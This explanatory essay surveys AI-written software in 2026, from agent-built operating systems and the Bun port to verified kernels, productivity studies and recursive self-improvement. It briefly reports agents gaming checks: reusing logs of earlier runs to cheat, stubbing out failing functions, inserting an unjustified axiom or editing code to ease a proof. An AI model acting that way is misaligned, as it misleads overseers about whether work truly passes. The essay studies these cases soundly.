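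Newer systems also work on theory, where the result is a proof and the evaluator can be a proof checker such as Lean. In August, Google (2026) said that teams of agents using Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Some of these concern algorithms directly, including methods for optimisation and for storing a language model's parameters in fewer bits. Google mentions a Lean check for only one of the seven, a conjecture of the computer scientist Donald Knuth about cycles, whose proofs are more than 40 pages long. The other six solutions remain the company's claims until outside experts have examined them.

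The same agents improved two freely available software libraries. In ParlayHash, which stores data for quick lookup, they doubled the rate of adding items and cut memory use by 25%. Google says both projects now include the changes, so other programmers can check the results by reading the code and timing it. These results, too, are improvements to existing software.

OpenAI has made bolder claims in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents solutions to ten open problems by an unreleased model, each with a version in Lean. As with Google's quantum circuits, people still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI put the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000, which the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) takes to be the cost per problem. He also points out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it spent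 that much on and failed to solve. Without that number, nobody can calculate the success rate or how many more solutions a faster computer would produce.

Willison also mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens for its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for weaknesses in cryptography. A cryptographic attack is an algorithm, and one that works is easy to recognise. People were still setting the direction, because they prompted the model to ignore easy targets and look for hard findings.

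The biggest claims are in the two unreviewed October manuscripts on 3-SAT. If either is right, an AI will have found a new method for one of the most studied problems in computer science, and the modest gains described above will be a poor guide to what AI can do.

### Algorithms that nobody can improve

For some problems, mathematicians have proved a lower bound, a minimum number of steps that every algorithm of a certain type must take. One example is the proof that no quantum search can beat Grover's algorithm, and a simpler one is the lower bound for sorting.

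Suppose an algorithm sorts a list using only comparisons between two items. Three names have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders. Each comparison has two outcomes, so two comparisons can tell apart at most four orders, and the algorithm will sometimes need a third. In general, n items have n! = n × (n−1) × … × 1 possible orders, and k comparisons can tell apart at most 2^k. The algorithm therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

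Any method that sorts a million names by comparing them two at a time needs at least about 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s and combines short sorted lists into longer ones, never needs more than 18.95 million. No AI, however intelligent, can find a comparison method that guarantees a saving of more than about 2.4% over merge sort. A faster computer would carry out the comparisons sooner, but it wouldn't reduce the number required.

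A lower bound applies only to methods that fit its assumptions, and an inventor can sometimes find one that doesn't. To sort a million six-digit numbers, a program can put them into ten piles by their last digit, gather the piles in order, and repeat this for each remaining digit from right to left. This takes six million placements but never compares two numbers, so the lower bound for sorting by comparison, though still true, doesn't apply.

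For many problems, proven bounds also don't rule out much faster algorithms. Any algorithm for multiplying two n×n matrices has to produce n² entries, so the exponent in its running time can't be lower than 2, but nobody knows whether an algorithm can get arbitrarily close to that. For 3-SAT, it is conjectured but not proven that every algorithm needs an enormous number of steps, so the two manuscripts can't be rejected on that basis alone.

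AI may also help find the limits on how efficient algorithms can be. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the ten OpenAI results include new lower bounds for computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a matrix. Such a result can save people and AI systems from searching for an algorithm that doesn't exist, though it doesn't make any program faster.

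## Operating systems written by AI in hours

A weak version of Premise 4 came true in 2026 on ordinary hardware. AI agents wrote small operating systems that start up and run programs, and one model wrote the core of a kernel in 38 minutes. But these systems followed familiar designs, and nobody would yet trust them with important work. Projects that aimed for dependable software took from eleven days to more than three months, even though agents did nearly all the writing.

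### Google's operating system

In May 2026, Google asked a team of agents for an operating system that could run FreeDoom, a free game based on the 1993 shooter Doom. The agents had to write the kernel, the file system and the drivers, which are programs that operate devices such as the keyboard and screen. The run cost $916.92 and used 93 subagents and 15,314 model calls. Google did not publish the running time. If the average call took ten seconds, the calls would have taken about 43 hours one after another. With several agents working at once, the run could have taken less than a day.

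Google divided the work among seven roles, with separate ones for planning, writing, reviewing and attacking the code. The Orchestrator, the agent that assigned the work, wrote no code. Another agent looked for cheating and had to complete a final audit before the team could report success.

A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, and a project of this size soon exceeds that limit. So after starting a set number of subagents, the Orchestrator saved its progress to files and handed over to a fresh copy of itself.

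The first complete build finished suspiciously fast. Google's team discovered that the agents had looked up conversations from earlier runs, which nobody had deleted. The team added safeguards against cheating and started again. The published figures describe the system from a fresh run.

That system ran the game, but it lacks floating-point arithmetic (calculation with fractions), hardware acceleration, complex multithreading and sandboxing, which isolates untrusted programs. A modern web browser relies on all four. Google also acknowledges that experienced developers would write better code.

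Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues published a critique the same week. They called the "single prompt" claim misleading, because Google itself mentioned instructions of "many thousands of lines" in its post. They also pointed out that Google hadn't defined what counted as human help, disclosed how many attempts preceded the successful one, or checked whether the agents had reproduced existing code. Small operating systems are a common student project, so a model has probably seen many of them in training. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could settle these questions.

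The complaint about the prompt is only partly fair. The thousands of lines in Google's post are the instructions that set up the team of agents, and the request for an operating system may have been short. Google also offered the same setup to customers on its $200-a-month plan, so outsiders could attempt a similar run. But Google's engineers may have tuned those instructions on this task, and they had definitely changed the setup after an earlier run went wrong. When Google announced further results from its agent teams in August, it didn't return to the May system.

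Rabanser and colleagues still accept the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. That is a reasonable reading, but the run provides much less evidence about whether agents could produce an operating system unlike any in their training data.

### A kernel in 38 minutes

Matt Suiche, who works on security agents at the company Tolmo, asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for a kernel modelled on the one in Windows and written in Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many common memory errors. His blog post *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* is written in the voice of an AI that calls Suiche "my human", but it includes detailed figures from the transcript. Fable planned the parts in order of dependency and wrote about 5,100 lines. The kernel then started in QEMU, a program that imitates a computer, and passed 14 tests of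 its own.

Some readers doubted that a model could write so much in 38 minutes, or start the kernel often enough to debug it. In *Fable 5's 38-Minute Kernel, Part II*, Suiche replies that Fable wrote about 407,000 tokens at 130 to 180 a second, and that starting the kernel takes about eight seconds. Fable also needed very few starts. It found two timing bugs with quick tests outside the emulator, and the kernel passed the first time it started. By Suiche's account, Fable saved time mainly by needing fewer attempts.

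However, the kernel couldn't run any software except its own tests, because it had no user mode, the restricted state in which a kernel runs ordinary programs. Adding user mode and much else took another eight days with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, which made about 1,290 edits. Afterwards the system could load unmodified Windows drivers and run three small Microsoft utilities. The Windows command prompt started but couldn't yet carry out arbitrary commands.

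The gap between 38 minutes and eight days is partly due to the change of model. Suiche used Opus for the later work because Fable has filters against cybersecurity tasks, which can also block harmless security work. Debugging against real Windows programs is also a different task from writing a kernel that only has to pass its author's tests. Suiche warns that the same model wrote both the kernel and the tests, and that nobody had yet tested the kernel with large numbers of random inputs or checked its timing systematically.

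### Two projects with better tests

A compiler is easier to test than an operating system, because the programs it produces can be checked against those from existing compilers. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, without internet access, wrote a compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. It is about 100,000 lines of Rust, can compile a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

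The agents worked well in parallel while hundreds of separate tests were failing, since each agent could pick a different one. But compiling Linux was a single huge test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. The 15 extra agents were almost useless until Carlini himself found a way to divide the work. His test program compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established free compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault had to involve that selection, so each agent could hunt for a different bug.

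The compiler still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produced, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations, but new features kept breaking old ones. His experiment dates from February, and stronger models have appeared since.

One of those models, a pre-release version of Fable 5, was used for a larger job in May. Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript outside a web browser, and its developers wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust to prevent a recurring type of crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. He thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner created Bun and now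 works for Anthropic, which sells the model, but the code and its change history are detailed enough to make his account credible.

That history shows that writing the code took little of the time. On 4 May, the first full day, the agents added about 800,000 lines, none of which worked yet. They spent the next ten days on compiler errors (about 16,000 at one point), crashes and failed tests. Some agents replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions.

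Bun already had a test suite written in a third language, so the team could run the same tests on both versions. On one type of Linux machine, the suite makes almost 1.4 million checks. The Rust version passed them all, yet Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that had stopped working. One came from a line that checks an assumption and also updates some data. Zig always ran that line, but Rust leaves the equivalent line out of the finished product, so the update happened only in the version developers use for debugging. The team has fixed all 19 regressions.

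| Project | Time | Cost in tokens | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's operating system | not published | $916.92 | other agents, and running FreeDoom |
| Suiche's kernel core | 38 minutes | not published | 14 tests by the same model |
| Carlini's compiler | two weeks | just under $20,000 | public test suites and GCC |
| Sumner's Bun port | 11 days | about $165,000 | Bun's existing test suite |

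After the port, Claude Code Security, an AI tool, carried out 11 rounds of security review, and another program began feeding random inputs to Bun's parsers continuously. Claude Code started using the Rust version on 17 June, about five weeks after the agents finished. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his computer. On 8 July, the new Bun was still available to the public only as a test release. This is the best example so far of AI-written system software in wide use, and it took weeks of checking after the 11-day port.

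### Known designs and new ones

All four projects had something to copy. Google's agents could draw on textbooks and student kernels, and Carlini's on decades of compiler design. Sumner asked for a translation that changed as little as possible. For Suiche's kernel, there was ReactOS, a free imitation of Windows that has been publicly available for many years, although he claims in his first post that the kernel had no earlier solutions to copy.

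The results still matter. Linux began as a new implementation of an old design, Unix, and it now runs most of the world's servers. If AI can reproduce known kinds of software cheaply, companies can have a system tailored to each new chip or device. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language, similarly concluded after reviewing Carlini's compiler that AI is automating implementation, which makes design and long-term maintenance more important.

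*OSFoundry* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds that division into its method. A specification of about 8,000 lines states what each part of an operating system must do, what it may assume about the other parts, and in what order events must happen. Agents then write the code for the system, SpecOS, from this specification. SpecOS starts up and passes all 70 of its functional tests. The team later changed the specification to add a graphical interface and three speed improvements, the best of which made one operation up to 4.41 times as fast. The improvements include copy-on-write, a decades-old technique that postpones copying a program's memory until something changes it.

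Designing a new operating system means deciding things that a specification like this already settles, such as what a process is, how programs share data and what the kernel should trust. Agents weren't given that task in any of these projects, so the results don't show that AI is unable to do it. But there is little evidence so far for the word "new" in Premise 4.

### From a system that starts to one people can trust

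The kernel in QEMU had to handle only a few emulated devices, whose behaviour is well documented. A desktop operating system needs drivers for thousands of real ones, and the makers of many devices publish no full description. An agent can write a driver quickly but needs the device to test it. Faulty drivers can do widespread damage. In July 2024, as Suiche recalls, one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

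People also choose an operating system for the programs it runs, and those programs depend on its existing behaviour, including its oddities. Linux developers have replaced the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, more than once. Each time, according to Zhang and colleagues, they had to preserve the behaviour that the rest of the system relied on. A new kernel starts with almost no programs and no existing behaviour to preserve. Suiche spent most of the eight days getting programs to run and supporting the behaviour they depend on.

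Maintenance gets harder as the system grows. Linux has grown from about 10,000 lines of code in 1991 to tens of millions, and a change in one part often forces changes elsewhere. When developers redesigned the feature that limits how much memory and processor time a group of programs may use, they also had to change memory management, scheduling, disk access and networking. Agents that see only part of the code can easily miss such connections. With a written record of these connections, OSFoundry was 1.8 times as accurate as OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on 11 Linux bug-fixing tasks. The sample is small, but the result suggests that part of the difficulty comes from missing information, which better tools can supply.

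Security is the hardest of these to test, because an attacker looks for the one case that the tests left out. A small kernel from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called xv6, gives a good example. It is a teaching system of 6,657 lines that students have read for many years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, found ten bugs in the kernel and an eleventh in one of its programs. One of them needs two programs to act within a tiny window of time:

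1. Program A deletes a file. The kernel marks the file's record on the disk as free, but for a moment still counts A as using it.
2. Program B creates a new file and receives the same record.
3. B deletes its file. Because the kernel still counts A as a user, it leaves the job of freeing the record to A.
4. A finishes. It has already done its freeing, so it doesn't do it again.

The record now belongs to no file and stays unusable until the computer restarts. A test would reveal this only if it interrupted both programs at exactly the wrong moments. Another bug could make a newly started program execute leftover instructions from an earlier one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found these bugs because they were trying to prove the kernel had none.

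### What it takes to prove a kernel correct

The usual benchmark for full verification is seL4, a small kernel for systems that must not fail. In 2009, an Australian team completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C behave exactly as defined in a mathematical description, for every possible input. The team reported that the proof took about 20 person-years. About 11 of those went into the proof of seL4 itself, and the rest into tools and methods that others could reuse. Writing the kernel took only a small fraction of that time. Later proofs also covered confidentiality, showing that information can't leak between programs that seL4 keeps apart.

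AI gave limited help with such proofs at the start of 2026. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two general reasoning models attempting a theorem from seL4 that experts proved in three steps. The models identified the setting but couldn't correctly apply one of seL4's standard proof commands. In April, *PROMISE* (2026) still described AI methods as far from being able to handle large verification projects.

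However, *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) had already reported in February that a language model proved one stage of a compiler correct in about 96 hours, without anyone writing proof steps by hand. Experts had needed several months for a related stage, but they also had to invent the method of proof, while the model followed a known one. Nobody recorded how many hours people spent supervising the model.

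The xv6 proof went much further, covering the whole kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich started around June with an idea and no framework, and took 102 days using many copies of Claude Code.

If the two authors were the whole team, the work took at most about 200 person-days, roughly 1/35 to 1/20 of the effort for seL4.

The two proofs cover different things, so the ratio is only a rough guide. In some ways the xv6 proof is stronger. It covers the finished machine code on a detailed model of the processor, with eight cores running at once and power failures possible at any moment. It also shows that no ordinary program, however hostile, can corrupt the kernel. The proof implies, for example, that if a user types `echo hello world`, the screen can show only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. But it doesn't guarantee that the system will respond at all, or that one program can't leak data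 to another. And xv6 is a teaching system, while seL4 is fast enough for real products.

The agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, about 240 for every line of the kernel. Nobody had to read them all, because a separate program, Rocq, checks every step. This is the best argument for Premise 4, because it means a computer can do part of the work of establishing that software can be trusted. Agents also helped with maintenance. Every change to xv6 altered the machine code and broke proofs throughout the project, and an agent could repair them within several hours.

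People still had to do much of the design. The agents working on the file system described everything in terms of raw disk blocks, and their proofs grew unmanageable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them reason about files and directories instead, and the agents then finished the task. On several other tasks, agents produced new lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof. The researchers then threw the work away and wrote a more exact goal, and in three cases they had to do this twice. Their prompts were about three times as long as their paper.

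The proof checker also needed help from people. One function was impossible to prove correct because of the file bug described above. An agent changed the kernel's code to make the proof easier, and on another attempt it assumed the missing fact as an axiom, which an automatic report of all axioms exposed. Later, a theorem about surviving crashes turned out to assume that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk, so it did not cover a user's saved files. An agent had noted this in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished.

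*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes a still bolder claim. Its author, a former Caltech professor with decades of experience in formal proof, reports using consumer AI products to build a system from application to chip design in five weeks of evenings and weekends. The layers are verified to different degrees, and the evidence is his own account. He argues that proof checking now saves time because it lets one person use far more AI-written code than he could review. The xv6 project supports this argument. In both projects, though, the people in charge were experts in specifying what a system should do.

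### What a faster computer would shorten

Writing the code would take almost no time. Some coding models already generate 1,000 tokens a second, and at that speed Fable's 407,000 tokens would take about seven minutes. On a machine a thousand times faster than the one Suiche used, they would take a little over two seconds. But his project would still have needed nearly all of the following eight days unless the machine also sped up the debugging.

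A much faster computer would probably speed up much of this work, since builds, tests and proof checks are all computation. Sumner's agents sometimes stalled for minutes because of a slow disk, and some files in the xv6 proof took several minutes to check. Revising that proof's specifications took about an hour per round. With faster hardware, agents that spent days repeating work without making progress would do so in minutes, and the researchers would learn sooner that their goal was unclear.

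They would still have to work out a better one. If their thinking and writing took only a tenth of the 102 days, an infinitely fast computer would still leave about ten days of work, by Amdahl's law. Testing drivers on real devices and seeing how a system behaves on millions of users' computers would take about as long as now.

Success in these projects also depended on more capable models rather than on speed. In Carlini's project, Opus 4.5 could write a working compiler but couldn't get it to compile any large program, while the later Opus 4.6 could. Google reports a similar improvement between two versions of Gemini.

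## How much AI speeds up software development

Google's operating system and the Bun port were single projects run by people who wanted to show what AI could do. Many companies have now used AI long enough for researchers to measure its effect on ordinary teams, and the gains are far smaller than the demonstrations suggest. In the two largest studies, output rose by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.8, depending on what the researchers counted.

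People often confuse four measures:

- **Share of code written by AI:** how much of the finished code came from a model.
- **Length of task completed:** how long a job AI can do by itself, measured by the time a person would need.
- **Code merged:** how many changes developers add to the shared code of a project.
- **Software released or used:** how many finished versions reach the public, and whether anyone uses them.

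### The share of code that AI writes

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also quotes Google as using AI in "almost all work that involves writing code or configuration", though Google gives no percentage. Both companies sell coding models, and outsiders can't check either claim.

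The share that outsiders can see is lower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period studied, 17% of their pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, showed traces of AI-written code. The true figure is probably higher, because developers can submit AI-written code under their own names.

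Even when measured accurately, the share of code that AI writes is weak evidence of how much it speeds up development. Suppose a developer writes 1,000 lines a month and an AI adds 4,000 more. The AI's share is 80%, but the developer is writing as much as before, and the extra lines may be of little use. And if writing code is only a small part of a developer's work, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup even when AI writes all the code.

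### The length of task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, measures how difficult a task AI can handle by how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the probability p that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t. In its simplest form, the curve is

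p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the agent's "50% time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the agent will complete 80% of three-hour tasks.

The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they can do. It also doesn't measure the amount of work. A thousand separate one-hour problems still count as one-hour tasks, because many agents could share them.

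METR's estimates depend heavily on which tasks it uses. It first put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, raised that estimate by 55%, to about three and a half hours, and lowered those for two versions of the older GPT-4 by 35% and 57%.

Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). In May, METR added the more capable Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Fitting the curve used to estimate the horizon requires enough tasks that the agent sometimes fails. When an agent completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few very long ones, and one faulty task can change it by hours.

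METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) on 20 November. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

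Steady exponential growth on METR's chart also doesn't mean that every step was equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, length makes almost no difference to how hard a task is for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

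The biggest doubt is whether these horizons apply to everyday work. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal OpenAI and Google data showing far shorter horizons on real projects. He adds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less detail, so his evidence covers only part of the industry.

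METR partly agrees with him. Its tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. The people it times are also new to the project, so they take longer than an employee who knows it. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a day and a half of an experienced developer's normal work.

### Whether developers work faster

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. The models they used are now more than a year and a half old, but people still cite the result as evidence that AI slows programmers down.

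Newer models speed developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, but METR no longer trusts this type of trial to measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up, so the measured speedup was probably too low. Many developers also now run several agents at once, which lets them get more done but doesn't show up in the time each task takes.

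Developers' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to the company's internal data, considered this very weak evidence. The employees had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

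### Code that gets merged

Benchmarks usually count a change as a success if it passes automatic tests. The maintainers who decide what to merge into a project also care whether others can read the code and whether it follows the project's conventions. A METR study by Whitfill and colleagues in March 2026 examined AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench. According to the summary in *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*, maintainers would have rejected half of them. Some of the rejected changes may have needed only small corrections, which an agent could have made after a reviewer's comments. Even so, a SWE-bench score overstates how much finished work an agent delivers.

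*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from a working company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers, none of whom were from the company, followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

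By April 2026, the company had reached its target, and AI had written about 90% of pull requests. Merged pull requests per engineer were 2.31 times the level of early 2025. The average number of pull requests per active developer, merged or not, rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times as many.

AI didn't necessarily cause all of this increase, because other things at the company changed too. To separate the effects, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level. Only about 12% came when the developer started using AI, and the rest built up with continued use. Other statistical methods gave average gains of 14% to 42%, and the lowest estimates were too uncertain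 to rule out chance.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how valuable the extra code was, and the company was unusually well suited to AI because it had many new projects and put no limit on the use of AI tools. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones the gain was only 12% and may have been zero. That could help explain why METR's trial, which used mature projects, found a slowdown.

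The company's spending on Claude Code is also a rough test of Premise 1. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending per developer rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Although spending is an imperfect measure of computing, and part of the increase came from developers who had just started using the tool, output grew far more slowly than the amount of AI the company bought.

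### Software that people release and use

Merging code doesn't deliver it to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

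The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. The kind of agent in the last column writes and edits code alongside the developer. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

| Measure | Increase with autocomplete | Additional increase with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
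| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Adding agents that work unattended brings the total increase to 180% for commits and 50% for projects. The total for releases is about 30%, which comes from the two types of tool in the table because unattended agents can't publish a release themselves.

These estimates may overstate the effect of AI, because developers may adopt a new tool just as they become busier. To check, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who had adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the estimated effect of AI, but not most of it. The figures for releases are less certain, because most developers rarely publish one. The study omits software that companies build for their own use, and its data end in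 early 2026, before the newest models.

Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Use of new software also didn't grow in Google's app store or the Chrome extension store.

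Doubling the number of apps hasn't doubled the amount of software people use. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people don't have time to find and try so many.

### Why the gains shrink

Somebody has to decide what a program should do before an agent can write it. Afterwards, others review the code, fit it into the existing system and release it, and users have to find it worthwhile. If only the coding gets faster, work piles up at the next stage.

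Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Their estimates for autocomplete suggest that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at the later stages. In the usual formula for such a model, if people's effort stays the same and a stage receives x times as much input, its output grows by a factor of

y = (0.75·x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

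Doubling the input multiplies output by about 1.4, and even unlimited input can't multiply it by more than 1.59. The table has five steps between lines of code and releases. If the formula applies to each step, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%.

That calculation assumes that AI only writes code. Agents have already exceeded the limit it sets because they can also test changes and open pull requests. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow if AI takes over more of the later stages. A faster computer could therefore have a much larger effect on a team whose agents do most of the process than on one whose agents only write code.

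Review is the best-documented bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. After the target was announced, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge.

The company coped mainly by having AI review code as well. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. That is encouraging, but counting undone changes wouldn't reveal code that works today and will be hard to maintain in three years.

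Fitting new code into an established system such as Linux is difficult. This may be one reason AI helped so little with the company's older code, though that code also used older technology. The last limit is the time users have to find and learn new programs, which a faster computer doesn't increase.

### A product with no hand-written code

OpenAI has published a much more favourable account. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a software product built by a team at the company using Codex agents, which wrote every line, including the tests and documentation. In five months the agents produced about a million lines of code and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team grew from three engineers to seven. Hundreds of people inside OpenAI have used the product.

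Lopopolo estimates that the work took about a tenth of the time writing the code by hand would have taken. Nobody built the same product by hand for comparison, and OpenAI sells Codex, so this is much weaker evidence than the two large studies. The team also started with no existing code and could arrange everything to suit the agents.

Even here, progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and clear structure. Once the agents worked quickly, progress was limited by how much the engineers could check, so the team gave the agents access to the running program. The agents could then reproduce a bug, fix it and confirm the fix themselves, and human review became optional.

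For a time the engineers spent every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up poor code. They later wrote their standards into automatic checks and had agents clean up the code regularly. Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design of such a system will stay coherent over several years.

### Brooks's argument

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks explained why faster programming might not produce much more software. He divided the difficulties of building software into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as awkward programming languages and slow computers. Essential difficulties come from the problem itself: working out exactly what the software must do, designing its parts to fit together, and testing that design.

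Brooks argued that earlier inventions had already removed much of the accidental difficulty. Unless the remaining accidental difficulty made up more than nine-tenths of all the work, removing it completely couldn't make programmers ten times as productive. He also argued that a machine ten times faster would speed up compiling, but programmers would still spend most of their day thinking.

One reply is that AI now does some of the thinking, which a faster computer would speed up. OpenAI's agents diagnosed faults, planned repairs and tested them, work that Brooks would have counted as partly essential. If Lopopolo's tenfold estimate is right, by Brooks's arithmetic either over nine-tenths of that project was accidental work or the agents did much of the essential work. The second is more plausible, given what the agents did.

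But the engineers still chose the priorities, turned users' complaints into exact requirements and judged the results. METR also tried and failed to get useful new tests from AI models, which suggests that the models are still weak at deciding what to build or measure. Brooks thought deciding what to build was the hardest part of building software, and he recommended quick prototypes because customers seldom know what they want until they have tried something. AI can now produce those prototypes in hours, but customers still have to try them.

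## How faster software development differs from recursive self-improvement

Copies of Claude translated Bun into Rust, but the job didn't make Claude any better at programming. The same is true of most software that AI writes. Premise 5, that better software makes the AI better and so the process feeds itself, can hold only for software used to make and run AI. A feedback loop does exist there, and it grew stronger in 2026. According to the most detailed estimate so far, the loop is too weak to keep accelerating by itself, but modest changes in the assumptions would reverse that result.

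### Five terms

At least three other claims lie between "AI writes code quickly" and "AI improves itself without limit", and people often cite evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faster coding | AI writes the same code in less time | Suiche's kernel core in 38 minutes |
| Faster software development | Finished software reaches its users sooner | about 30% more releases among developers who adopted AI tools |
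| Automated AI R&D | AI does the work of producing better AI: ideas, code, data, experiments and training runs | an agent that plans and runs a training experiment |
| Recursive self-improvement | an AI system helps make a better AI system, which is then better at making the next one | a model finds a better training method, and its successor finds another |
| Intelligence explosion | recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less | none so far |

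None of these guarantees the next. A company could fully automate its AI research and still see progress slow every year if new ideas became harder to find faster than its AI researchers improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that Good's intelligence explosion might not happen for this reason.

Definitions of "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion" also vary. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord counts any process in which AI helps build better AI as recursive self-improvement, even if people still do almost all the work. By that standard it began years ago, since researchers were using AI to find better training methods for neural networks in 2016. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that has taken over the whole process, and the company says it hasn't reached that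 point, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" vary even more. Cunningham and colleagues use it for capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time, which is a much stricter test than making years of progress in months.

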